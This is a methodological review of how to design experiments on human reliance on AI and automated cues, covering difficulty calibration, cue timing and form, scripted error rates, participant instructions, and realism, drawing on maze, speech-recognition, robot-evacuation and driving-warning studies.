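| One level per participant | Average unaided accuracy, approximately | Differences between people with differences in what they saw or heard |
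| Several levels within each participant | The person | The effect of a level with the effect of having just met an easier or harder one |

Vasconcelos and colleagues used fixed levels of maze difficulty and gave participants in the hard condition fewer trials because each maze took so long. This kept the sessions manageable but gave those participants less practice with the assistant. Fixed levels are the right choice for a study meant to predict what will happen in a workplace where everyone gets the same audio or pictures. The experimenter should then measure each person's unaided accuracy and compare each person with their own ideal.

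Pescetelli and Yeung set the difficulty separately for each of their 46 participants, who judged which of two boxes contained more dots. One box had 200 plus d dots and the other had 200 minus d. A staircase adjusted d for each person to target 70.7% accuracy, and d averaged 9.6. After giving a first answer, participants heard the opinion of a virtual advisor who was right 60% or 80% of the time, and could revise their answer. They gave more weight to the more accurate advisors, even without feedback. Because the staircase had brought participants to similar accuracy, unequal ability is unlikely to explain why some learned whom to trust faster than others. The drawback is that the task is less realistic, since tasks at work usually aren't made easier for people who are worse at them.

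To learn how difficulty changes reliance, an experimenter needs several difficulty levels, preferably placed on each person's own psychometric curve. *Transcutaneous cervical vagus nerve stimulation improves sensory performance in humans* ran five QUEST procedures per person to target five accuracies, from 55% to 95% in the listening task. *Walking modulates visual detection performance according to stride cycle phase* used a quicker method, running QUEST for one target accuracy and then spreading seven levels around the estimate.

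Mixing difficulty levels leaves few wrong cues at each level. With 200 trials, four levels and an 80% reliable cue, each participant sees only ten wrong cues per level, and an agreement rate based on ten trials has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Experience also carries over between trials, so a participant who catches an obvious error on an easy trial may distrust the next cue on a hard one. Giving each level its own block reduces this carry-over but makes it harder to separate the effect of difficulty from those of practice and fatigue, so different participants should get the blocks in different orders.

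### Practice, fatigue and adaptation

A level that is right at the start of a session may be wrong half an hour later. People get better at understanding distorted speech with practice, they tire, and their eyes can keep adapting to darkness for twenty minutes or more. If practice lowers Ana's midpoint by 1.5 dB after calibration, her unaided accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, and ideal agreement with wrong cues falls from 64% to 40%. An experimenter who sees participants follow fewer wrong cues over time could easily conclude that they had learned to distrust the assistant.

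Calibration should therefore come after practice, and after participants have spent some time in the same noise or darkness. Grassi and colleagues had their laboratory listeners answer six easy trials in a row correctly before starting. The experimenter can detect later changes only by continuing to measure unaided accuracy. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices studied 40 example images of blood cells before judging whether others showed a particular cell type. Every phase included the same 20 images. Repeating a set makes phases directly comparable, though people may remember some of the images. New items of matched difficulty avoid that problem but make the comparison noisier.

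### Keeping cues out of the staircase

A staircase that runs while cues are on the screen measures the participant and the assistant together. Suppose the cue is right 80% of the time and a participant copies it on every trial. The participant then gets two in a row right 64% of the time, so the two-correct rule makes the task harder more often than easier. The noise keeps increasing until the word is inaudible, and the experimenter finds heavy reliance that the procedure caused. The noise would also keep increasing for an ideal participant, because someone who uses an 80% cue well never scores below 80% and so never settles at 70.7%.

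The stricter four-correct rule distorts difficulty in a different way. The copier gets four in a row right only 41% of the time, so the task keeps getting easier for the copier without limit. An ideal participant would settle at an unaided accuracy of about 75%, and someone who ignored the cue would settle at 84%. Each person's difficulty would therefore depend on how they used the assistant, which is the behavior the study is supposed to measure.

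In an answer-first design, the staircase can continue as long as only the answers given before the cue affect it. Participants who put little effort into their first answers will then get an easier task. Pescetelli and Yeung discouraged low effort by giving no advice on ten of every 50 trials, so the first answer was the only one. They also planned to exclude anyone whose task kept getting easier during the experiment, which they took as a sign of guessing, but nobody met that criterion.

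### Screens and headphones at home

In online studies, personal levels also compensate for much of the shift that cheap earphones or a small screen causes in a participant's curve. The participant must keep the same device, volume and distance from the screen from calibration to the end of the study. The calibrated level then reflects the equipment as well as the participant's hearing or eyesight, which is rarely a problem in a reliance study.

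Asking people to wear headphones isn't enough, because about 40% of ordinary online participants either ignored the instruction or used poor ones, according to *Remote testing for psychological and physiological acoustics* (Peng, Waz and colleagues, 2022). That figure comes from the test in *An online headphone screening test based on dichotic pitch* (Milne, Bianco and colleagues, 2020), which takes under three minutes and uses a faint tone that people can hear only when each ear receives a separate sound. Combining this test with a second one reduces the share who pass without proper headphones to about 7%. Peng and colleagues also recommend including easy catch trials and asking participants afterwards whether anything distracted them.

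Room noise also affects difficulty, because it adds to the noise in the recording. Grassi and colleagues consider a room below 45 decibels quiet enough, and a phone app can measure the level. Viewing distance similarly affects difficulty with pictures, because sitting farther from the screen makes the image look smaller and hides fine detail. In the online experiments of *The functional role of spatial anisotropies in ensemble perception*, participants resized an on-screen bank card to match a real one, and the program then used the position of the eye's blind spot to estimate their distance from the screen.

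### Checks to report

The most important figure to report is unaided accuracy in the final experiment, measured with the same timing, items and screen layout as the aided trials. The staircase's target accuracy can't replace this measurement. If a paper reports only "we calibrated participants to 75%", readers can't calculate what an ideal participant would have done.

Readers also need to know how much accuracy varies across people, corrected for chance. If each person completes 50 unaided trials at 75% accuracy, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 6 points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the standard deviation of people's true accuracies is only about 5 points.

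Confidence ratings taken before the cue show whether participants know when they are likely to be wrong. If they are as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, they have no basis for overruling the cue on clear trials and following it on unclear ones, so it is unfair to judge them against the ideal participant. Cohen and colleagues measured confidence on a five-point scale before and after participants saw the AI's answer. Accuracy rose when participants saw the answer, but confidence rose only when they also saw an explanation, so neither can be inferred from the other.

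Participants should also rate how hard the task felt at each level. Vasconcelos and colleagues confirmed from participants' comments that the hard mazes felt harder. Perceived difficulty can differ from measured difficulty, for instance if a dim scene feels difficult but barely lowers accuracy. Participants who then follow more cues are responding to how hard the task seems. The formulas for an ideal participant depend on accuracy, so they would count the extra agreement with wrong cues as over-reliance.

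## Designing the assistant's cue and its errors

After setting the noise level, the experimenter can design the assistant. A script can present a cue in any form, at any time, and make it wrong exactly as often as the study requires. These choices can change how often people follow wrong cues, even when the pictures or sounds stay the same.

### The form of the cue

A cue can name the answer, like the word "truck", or direct attention, like an arrow. Warden, Wickens and colleagues, in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, compared cues in a search task. Participants studied a picture of a small object made of toy blocks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 such objects around a room. They wore a headset that added one of three cues to their view: an arrow pointing to the object, a map of the room with the object highlighted, or an icon (a picture of the object that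 stayed in view).

For 28 of the participants, two of the 12 trials with each form had a wrong cue. On those trials the target was missing from the room, and the arrow and the map indicated a look-alike. The correct response was to report the target absent. The last column below combines trials with correct and wrong cues in those proportions.

| | Accuracy, cue correct | Accuracy, cue wrong | Accuracy overall |
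|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 76% |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | 74% |

Without a cue, participants were right 65% of the time. The arrow helped most when it was correct and misled most when it was wrong, though the map misled people about as often. Participants were still slightly more accurate overall with the arrow than with the icon, and they were much faster. If people kept responding to each cue in the same way, the icon would lead to higher accuracy only if cues were correct less than about 77% of the time.

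Warden and colleagues attribute nearly all the errors with a wrong arrow to automation bias, but the comparison with the icon is not quite fair. On wrong-cue trials, the icon still showed the true target, so participants could compare it with the look-alike. Participants with the arrow had only their memory of the picture, and they would have had to search the whole room to be sure the target was absent. The 65% unaided accuracy comes mainly from trials with the target present, so it doesn't measure how often people would have chosen the look-alike without a cue. A few uncued trials with a look-alike and no target would have measured this.

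Changing only how a cue presents the same advice seems to matter less. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley (2019) reused their orange-or-blue dot task, again with a 93% reliable aid. Along with its advice, the aid showed the strength of its evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating, and in another experiment in words, with or without a graphic. Participants performed about equally well with every format and fell short of the ideal with all of them. In the used-car experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer displays of the AI's advice changed how often people followed it but not how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect.

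A plain one-word cue is a good default. It makes ideal behavior simple to calculate, because the participant has only the cue's reliability to consider. An arrow or a marker on the object will probably change where participants look as well as what they believe.

### When the cue arrives

A cue that appears with the picture can influence a participant's first impression, whereas a delayed cue gives them time to form one before seeing it. Baker and colleagues tested this difference in their May 2026 drone study, using the same red and blue markers as in their 2025 experiment. In three blocks of 50 objects, the marker was colored from the start and was programmed to be right 78% of the time. In three other blocks, the color appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time.

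| | Instant cue, 78% reliable | Delayed cue, 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct cues | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong cues | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Wrong cues per participant, approximately | 33 | 15 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that timing determines how the team fails, with an instant cue causing "blind compliance" and a delayed one causing hesitation. But the delayed cue was also more reliable, so the difference can't be attributed to timing or reliability alone. Higher reliability alone should have led sensible participants to follow more wrong cues, but they followed fewer, so the delay is a plausible explanation, though not the only one.

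Participants had only 2.5 seconds to answer from the moment the marker appeared. With the delayed cue, some may have answered before the color arrived, so a wrong cue couldn't have misled them. Others had as little as 0.9 seconds left to answer once the color arrived. Late answers counted as misses, so some errors may have come from running out of time. The wrong cues also fell on different objects in the two conditions, and the 15 in the delayed condition may have been easier to recognize.

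The paper also describes the lighting inconsistently. Its design section describes the scene as "strictly fixed" in darkness, but its procedure section describes blocks that alternated between low and high workload, as in the 2025 study. The second description may be left over from that study. If it is accurate, lighting may also have differed between the two assistants.

"Blind compliance" is a poor description of the result in any case. Someone who followed every wrong marker would have scored 0% on those trials, and these participants scored 50.2%. They also followed fewer wrong markers than an ideal participant would have under the signal detection model. With the instant cue, their accuracies correspond to a d' of about 1.1. An ideal participant with that sensitivity would have followed about 71% of the wrong markers, and they followed at most 50%. With the delayed cue, d' was about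 1.6, and they followed at most 39% of the wrong markers, compared with about 73% for an ideal participant. As with the 2025 study, these estimates are rough.

To separate speed from reliability, an experimenter could give both assistants the same reliability, or test each speed at both 78% and 90%. The experimenter could also block answers in both conditions until the slowest cue has appeared, so that everyone sees the cue and has the same minimum time to look at the object. If participants must be free to answer early, the experimenter should log whether each answer came before or after the cue.

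### How many wrong cues a study needs

A reliable assistant gives researchers few chances to observe over-reliance. In 40 trials with a cue that is right 90% of the time, a participant sees four wrong cues, so the measured rate at which they follow wrong cues can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the participant would follow half of all wrong cues in the long run, the rate measured from four cues has a standard error of 25 percentage points.

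The next table shows how this affects a study that compares two groups of 50 people. It assumes that people follow about half of the wrong cues on average and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The last column gives the difference between groups that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| Trials and cue reliability | Wrong cues per person | Standard error for one person | Detectable difference between groups |
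|---|---|---|---|
| 40 trials, 90% | 4 | 25 points | 17 points |
| 40 trials, 80% | 8 | 18 points | 14 points |
| 40 trials, 60% | 16 | 13 points | 13 points |
| 200 trials, 90% | 20 | 11 points | 13 points |

A comparison of groups gains little from more than about eight wrong cues per person, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between people. At that point, recruiting more participants helps more. A study of how individuals differ needs more wrong cues per person. With only four, less than half of the variation in measured agreement would reflect real differences between people, so a correlation with age or experience, for example, would appear much weaker than it is.

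Lowering reliability is the easiest way to get more wrong cues, but it also changes how much participants should rely on the assistant. An ideal participant with a d' of 2 follows 54% of wrong cues from a 90% reliable assistant but only about 21% from a 60% reliable one. Few people would use a 60% reliable assistant at work. A reliability of about 80% is a reasonable compromise for many laboratory studies. A study of highly reliable assistants needs long sessions or large samples.

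The experimenter should fix the number of wrong cues each participant sees instead of generating errors at random on each trial. With an independent 10% chance of error on each of 40 trials, about one participant in 12 would see at most one wrong cue, and about one in 24 would see eight or more. The assistant's accuracy would then differ considerably between participants who were supposed to have the same assistant.

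### Does the assistant work from the same noisy input?

If a real system works from the same noisy input as participants, its reliability may fall as the task gets harder. In *Guided By AI* (2024), a study of AI guidance for exploring data, participants reported slightly less trust in the hard condition, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The AI was also less accurate in that condition, so the study couldn't separate the effect of task difficulty from that of the AI's accuracy.

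The type of degradation matters a lot for speech recognizers. *Automatic speech recognition and the transcription of indistinct forensic audio* (Loakes, 2024) tested eight commercial systems on 44 seconds of a band rehearsal with four speakers, some far from the microphone and some talking over each other. The best system, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's Whisper, transcribed about 69% of the 116 words, and 72.5% of its output was correct, so it got about half of the recording right. In an earlier experiment with a section of the same recording, even the best 11 of 40 human transcribers got only 50% to 62% right.

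Newer recognizers do much better with background noise. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) had 20 listeners transcribe sentences at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB, with replays allowed, and gave the same recordings to several recognizers.

| | Word accuracy, clean speech | Word accuracy, noisy speech |
|---|---|---|
| Human listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
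| Whisper Large v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| wav2vec2 | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |

An experimenter can therefore use a real recognizer on the same noisy audio and still have an assistant that is more accurate than participants, which suits a study of under-reliance. Other kinds of degradation may favor people. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), nine volunteer listeners could usually repeat what a target voice said among other voices, but a recognizer's transcripts of overlapping speech were largely unintelligible.

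Greater accuracy doesn't make a recognizer's errors independent of participants' errors. De Oliveira and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 between listeners' accuracy and that of the Parakeet and Whisper models on individual recordings. The recordings ranged from clean speech to speech damaged by noise-removal software, so the correlation at a single noise level is probably lower. But wrong captions are still likely to be more common on the recordings that people struggle with, as in the earlier calculations of shared errors.

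A less accurate recognizer would give more wrong cues, but the errors might be too easy to catch. De Oliveira and colleagues note that systems of the type used in QuartzNet and wav2vec2 are prone to linguistic mistakes because they don't model how one piece of output depends on another. If a caption isn't proper English, a participant can tell it's wrong even without having heard anything.

### Scripted errors or real ones

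Scripted errors make a study easier to interpret. The experimenter can set the cue's exact reliability, keep errors independent of difficulty, and show the same picture with a correct cue to one participant and a wrong cue to another. If participants choose "car" for that picture more often when the cue is "car" than when it is "truck", the picture can't explain the difference.

The main risk is that the script makes mistakes no real system would make. A classifier might confuse a car with a truck, but a script that picks wrong labels at random from 16 categories will sometimes label a car an oven. Participants will easily catch that error and may stop trusting the assistant. Warden and colleagues avoided this by directing wrong cues to objects that resembled the target, which they describe as the kind of error a machine learning system might make. When the cues are labels, an experimenter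 can run a real classifier on the pictures and take the wrong cues from its errors.

Errors in scripted captions should mostly be substitutions of one word for another if the captions are meant to imitate a transcription system like the one in *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant. That system made about 9.3 errors per 100 words in noise at 10 dB, and 8.7 of them were substitutions. Human listeners in Harrington's study mostly left words out, so a recognizer may supply a wrong word exactly where the listener has a gap.

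Speech recognizers differ in the errors they make. On whispered speech, four of the systems in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) left out 26% to 32% of the words, while the others left out at most 3%. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), Whisper can also write a sentence when the audio contains no speech. A designer should choose one system and copy its errors, or at least state which kinds of error the script includes.

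A system's real errors are better evidence about how people would use that system, because they look like the errors users would see and occur on cases that are hard for the system. The experimenter can also truthfully tell participants that the advice comes from AI. However, each item usually has only one cue, so the items with wrong cues differ from the others in content and often in difficulty. The experimenter therefore has to measure unaided accuracy separately on the wrong-cue items.

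Many studies record a real model's answers and then select items to obtain the desired reliability. Zhang, Tong and colleagues did this in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* with a model that predicted people's occupations from short biographies. The model was right on 86% of its test data and on 80% of the items selected for participants. This method uses real model errors while letting researchers control how many participants see. The mix of items is still artificial, so the study can't show how often people would be misled in ordinary use.

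### Easy or hard items

Participants can catch wrong cues more easily on clear pictures, but these errors may also damage trust more. If an assistant calls an obvious truck a car, a participant may conclude that its advice on unclear pictures is worthless too. In older target-detection research, people whose aid made mistakes on easy trials disagreed with it more on difficult ones. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) offers weaker support. Across 40 picture-recognition trials, trust fell marginally more after an aid's failure when the participant had already answered correctly without help.

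Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this idea with 577 US adults and a tool for drawing diagrams. Participants first watched ten demonstrations, each showing a request and the diagram the tool produced. One, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex, contained errors. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's performance and bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

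The bidding procedure gave participants a reason to bid exactly what using the tool was worth to them. After each bid, the computer drew a random price. If the bid was at least that high, the participant paid the random price and used the tool. Participants who bid too high risked paying more than the tool was worth to them, and those who bid too low risked missing it at a price they would have accepted.

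More errors lowered the average bid, from $0.27 after one error to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Average bids did not differ significantly between participants who saw errors on easy diagrams ($0.23) and those who saw them on hard ones ($0.25, p = 0.161).

This is weak evidence that placement doesn't matter. With a standard error of about $0.01, the result is compatible with no effect or with one of about $0.03, as large as the drop from one error to three. The bids were also fairly insensitive to reliability. If participants cared only about the expected payment, bids of $0.27 and $0.21 would imply that they expected success 54% and 42% of the time, a gap of 12 points, compared with 40 points between the tool's demonstrated success rates of 90% and 50%. Participants had to write their own requests to the tool, so their bids may also reflect effort and doubts about their own skill.

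Placement did affect the expectations of AI that participants reported in a questionnaire, and Anthis and colleagues suggest that beliefs may change without changing what people will pay. The pattern of errors was also easy to spot. Someone who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less for those and more for complex ones, leaving the average bid almost unchanged.

The experiment also differed from most reliance studies because participants decided whether to buy access to a tool before seeing its output, and never had to judge whether a particular cue was wrong. In a noisy-picture study, an error on a clear picture could still make people reject later cues on unclear ones. Until someone tests this directly, designers should control the difficulty of wrong-cue items instead of assuming that it doesn't affect later reliance.

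When there are few wrong cues, placing them at random can spread them unevenly between easy and hard pictures. Suppose half of 40 pictures are clear and half are noisy, and the script chooses four at random for wrong cues. For about one participant in nine, all four will fall in the same half. Assigning two to each half prevents this. The experimenter can also prepare ten versions of the session, each with wrong cues on a different four pictures, so that every picture has a wrong cue in exactly one version. Across participants, the pictures with wrong cues are then as difficult on average as the others.

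### Early or late in the session

An early error can change how participants treat later cues. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with a fault-management aid before it first failed, and found that failures affected trust and complacency more than correct recommendations did. A participant who sees a wrong cue on the second trial may therefore treat the next 30 cues differently from someone whose first wrong cue comes on the thirtieth.

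Zhang, Tong and colleagues spread the errors evenly by dividing 50 biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong prediction in each block. They randomized the order of the blocks and of the biographies within them. This let them measure agreement with wrong predictions throughout the session. Among participants who did all 50 biographies in one sitting, the fitted rate of agreement rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last. Participants also spent less time on each biography as the series went on.

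The increase could come from fatigue or from growing trust. Zhang, Tong and colleagues tried to separate these by giving some participants the ten blocks as separate short sessions, but those participants found the many sessions annoying, and the comparison was inconclusive. With 47 people in four conditions, each block's figure for a condition also comes from only about 12 answers. The block design is still worth copying. In a study with 40 trials and 90% reliability, putting one wrong cue in each block of ten would prevent the errors from all falling early for one participant and late for another.

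### What participants are told

Instructions about the assistant are part of the experimental treatment. Warden and colleagues told participants with imperfect cues that the aids "may NOT BE PERFECTLY RELIABLE, meaning you may not fully rely on them". A participant could read "may not" as a warning or a prohibition, and neither reading conveys that five cues in six were correct. A clearer instruction would be: "The suggestions are right about eight times in ten. Use them however you like to get as many answers right as you can."

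A wrong cue does not deceive participants who know that the cue is sometimes wrong, because errors are then part of the task they agreed to. Baker and colleagues call their wrong markers "deceptive", although participants knew that the AI was imperfect. Experimenters do deceive participants if they describe a script as a working AI or overstate its reliability.

Giving participants a false reliability figure also distorts the measurement of over-reliance. Suppose the cue is right 80% of the time and participants have a d' of 2. An ideal participant who knows the true figure follows 38% of wrong cues, while one who believes a false claim of 95% follows 68%. The extra 30 percentage points come from believing the experimenter, so counting them as over-reliance on the assistant would be unfair. A study of exaggerated claims about AI could justify this deception, but most studies of task difficulty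 don't need it.

A scripted assistant is harder to describe honestly, because people may respond differently to "AI" than to "a computer program". An experimenter who needs to call the assistant "AI" can use recorded answers from a real model. If the answers are scripted, "a simulated AI assistant" is accurate and still tells participants what the cue represents. If the study depends on participants believing that the AI is real, the experimenter should get ethical approval for that specific deception and ask participants whether they suspected anything before revealing it.

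Experimenters sometimes need to withhold information without lying. Anthis and colleagues didn't show participants the results of their own requests until the end, so that participants couldn't learn from those results while bidding. Experimenters can similarly tell participants how many wrong cues to expect but not where they will appear. When pay depends on accuracy, experimenters should also give every group the same number of wrong cues, unless they are studying reliability. Otherwise, participants in one group would earn less because of errors the experimenter planted.

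Anthis et al. and Baker et al. both debriefed their participants. In a useful debriefing, the researchers explain which parts of the assistant were simulated and that they chose its errors. If the study involved any deception, they should also let participants withdraw their data. Participants who followed many wrong cues may leave thinking they are gullible, so the researchers should tell them that following some of those cues was sensible.

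## Keeping the situation realistic

A task with noisy pictures and a scripted cue can be unrealistic in three ways, and fixing one may not improve the others.

| | What it means | How raising the difficulty can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The scene looks and sounds like the real one | Phase noise gives pictures that no camera would take |
| Cause of the difficulty | Something in the situation explains why the participant can't see or hear well | A gray square over a truck has no explanation except the experiment |
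| Conditions of use | Stakes, error rates and ways of checking match real use | Wrong cues become common, mistakes cost nothing, and participants can't move closer or replay the sound |

The cause of the difficulty matters because people use it to judge the assistant. A driver in fog may reasonably expect a system with radar to detect more than they can, but a participant looking at an image with phase noise cannot tell whether the assistant worked from the clean image or the noisy one. If they assume it was the noisy one, they will expect its suggestions to get worse as noise increases, and may ignore them just when they would help most. With a scripted assistant, researchers can fix this by telling participants that the suggestions are equally reliable at every noise level.

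Error rates are harder to make realistic. Many real assistants are wrong far less than 20% of the time. An ideal decision-maker with a d' of 2 would agree with 38% of wrong cues if the cue were 80% reliable, but with 90% of them if it were 99% reliable. Agreement with wrong cues measured at 80% reliability is therefore a poor predictor of agreement with a more reliable assistant at work.

Experimenters can keep errors rare if they recruit more people. Suppose each participant does 60 trials and sees a single wrong cue near the end. With 200 people in each of two groups, the study could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points. With eight wrong cues per participant, about 50 people per group could detect the same difference, so the realistic error rate requires about four times as many participants.

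The chance to check the AI's answer is the part of the real situation that designers most often remove. When people over-rely on AI at work, they often could have checked its answer, such as by opening the original document or walking over to look, but didn't. Researchers can't observe that failure if participants can only ever see the noisy picture. The designer could add a button that shows a clearer version of the picture for a few seconds, and log who presses it. In a listening task, the button could replay the clip with the caption hidden, since a visible caption can change what people hear.

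The time the check takes should also be reasonable for what it earns participants. Suppose an ideal participant is right 89% of the time with the cue, the button would raise this to 99%, and each correct answer pays 10 cents. Pressing the button then earns about 1 cent more per trial on average. If the check takes six seconds and participants value their time at $12 an hour, it costs them 2 cents, so they are better off skipping it. An experimenter who wants to treat skipping as careless has to raise the pay or shorten the check.

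### Realistic scenery

More realistic scenery can increase reliance on a cue. In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) asked 16 military personnel to pilot an unmanned aircraft and search for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at two levels of realism. The display cued some targets with 100% or 75% reliability. Cues helped participants find targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller when the cues were less reliable. When the cues were reliable, participants relied on them more in the more realistic terrain.

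Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, a dissertation with the same pattern of results for expected and unexpected targets, found that realism had no direct influence on trust in the display. Yeh attributed the effects of realism to the targets, which were harder to see in the more realistic scene.

Both findings can hold, because people who see the target less clearly have more reason to follow a cue, even if their opinion of it stays the same. Suppose realistic terrain lowers d' from 2 to 1 in a two-choice task with a 75% reliable cue. An ideal participant would then follow 73% of wrong cues instead of 33%, with no change in trust. The formulas fit 100% reliable cues less well, because an ideal participant who knew that a cue was never wrong would always follow it. Real participants can't be sure that a cue is never wrong, so how well they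 see the target still matters. Even a cue that is never wrong can do harm if people miss something else while looking where it directs them.

To test appearance alone, an experimenter would make the targets in the realistic terrain slightly more visible, until unaided accuracy was the same in both versions. Otherwise, the study would also measure the effect of difficulty.

*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with cues drawn into a real building. Its 32 participants wore a headset and had to choose quickly among four targets on two floors, with suggestions from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The headset showed the targets through the walls in one condition and on a flat map in the other. Participants over-relied on the AI more with the view through the walls.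 Liu and colleagues attributed this partly to the highly realistic visuals, but also to trouble perceiving the scene and to illusions about how close the targets were. The last two would make the AI's suggestions harder to check, however realistic the display looked.

### Following a robot through smoke

Smoke gives people a natural reason to be unsure where to go. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in a mock fire after seeing it make mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the procedure. A robot labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. On the way, it took some of them into the wrong room and drove in circles. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway and set off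 an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the brightly lit robot pointing to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway they had entered through, which had exit signs, was in a different direction.

All 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just watched it perform badly. The researchers also tested more obvious failures with another 16 people. In one version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World, in *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), that of the 42 participants overall, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit.

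The researchers suggest that participants under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. *The Development of Overtrust* (Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, 2021) adds that people who feel in danger may be glad to hand over some responsibility.

It isn't clear, though, that following the robot was a mistake. The back exit existed, and an emergency robot might well know where the fire is. Participants also knew they were in a university study, where a real fire was unlikely and doing as the robot directed was a reasonable way to cooperate. Alan Wagner, who worked on the experiment, acknowledges in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021) that convincing sham emergencies are hard to create when people know they are in an experiment, and that word of the trick spreads quickly around a campus. The dark room is better evidence of over-reliance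 because the advice was visibly poor, but at most 16 people saw that version.

The study also has a ceiling problem. Because everyone followed the robot, the experiment can't show whether the robot's earlier mistakes made people less willing to follow it. None of the thirteen people who saw the robot fail refused to follow it, but the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 20%.

Later experiments also found that most people followed the robot. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm without warning in a study with 112 participants, and about 95% followed a robot's guidance to a distant, less familiar exit. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), by the same team, describes 14 people, apparently from the same experiment, who were each alone with one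 robot, and 12 of them followed it. Both exits had signs, and nothing in the situation made either exit the better choice, so following the robot meant little more than a longer walk.

People were less forgiving in virtual buildings. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) had online participants find their way out of two office-like mazes, choosing before each one whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, a fast exit earned a bonus of up to $1 per maze. In the other, participants had to act as if in a real emergency and "survived" only if they got out within 60 seconds. The table covers participants who used the robot in the first maze.

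| | Used the robot again after good guidance | Used the robot again after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonus | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Pretend emergency | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |

Bad guidance lowered self-reported trust by 53% in both experiments, but it changed behavior much more in the pretend emergency. Some participants in the bonus experiment said they had used the robot again out of curiosity. Robinette and colleagues suspect that cash is a flawed way to create risk in studies of trust. A $1 bonus may be too small to support that conclusion, since it is easy to give up for the fun of seeing what the robot does next. The robot's appearance and the instructions also differed between the two experiments.

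About half of the participants in the pretend emergency abandoned a robot that had failed them, whereas nobody in the main smoke experiment did. The smoke may be the reason, but the robot's earlier failure was also different. In the mazes it had failed to find an exit, while in the real building it had failed to find a conference room, which is weaker evidence about how well it knows the exits.

A virtual setting doesn't always change the result. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation study in virtual reality and found that exit choices, evacuation times and trust closely matched the original. However, if nearly everyone follows the robot in both settings, the results could easily match even if virtual reality would miss subtler effects. Wagner describes mixed results from physical experiments meant to confirm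 earlier simulations.

Testing a participant alone in an empty building also removes other people, who are one of the main checks that real evacuees have. In a virtual experiment that Wagner describes, 75% of participants followed a robot that led them all the way to an exit. Only 45% did so when they saw a crowd running the other way, and fewer than 12% when the robot had also made an earlier mistake.

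### Warnings on the road

Real dashcam footage looks realistic and is naturally difficult, but a study that uses it can still have unrealistic error rates. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers clips of one to five seconds and sounded three quick beeps to warn of hazards.

In the first experiment, every clip contained a hazard, and 46 drivers reported whether it was on the left or the right. Warning beeps made the drivers faster, even when the beeps began a tenth of a second after the hazard did. Beeps half a second before the hazard cut response times by about 400 milliseconds but lowered accuracy by about 3%. The warning system missed a fifth of the hazards but never gave a false alarm.

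The second experiment tested 48 new drivers. Only half of the clips contained a hazard, and some beeps were now false alarms. The presence or absence of a beep correctly indicated whether there was a hazard on 80% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. The warnings no longer helped either group detect hazards faster or more accurately.

False alarms are a plausible reason, but hazards also became less common, and drivers who had only needed to locate a hazard now had to decide first whether there was one. A group with hazards in half of the clips and no false alarms would have shown how much the false alarms mattered. Song and Wolfe also suggest that drivers had little room to improve, since their average accuracy was 93%. That can't easily explain why the beeps didn't make drivers faster, because drivers took an average of 1.67 seconds to respond even when a beep came with the hazard.

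Hazards appeared in half of all clips, which Song and Wolfe point out is still far more often than in real driving. The hazard rate affects how often a beep is correct. In the 80% group, the system beeped for 80% of hazards and 20% of safe clips, so 80 of every 100 beeps were correct. Suppose the same system met a hazard in only one clip in 100. Out of 1,000 clips, it would beep for 8 of the 10 hazards and for 198 of the 990 safe clips, so only about 4% of beeps would be correct. It would be sensible for a driver to ignore most of them. The experiment can't show how drivers would respond to such a system. Testing that requires rare hazards as well as imperfect warnings.

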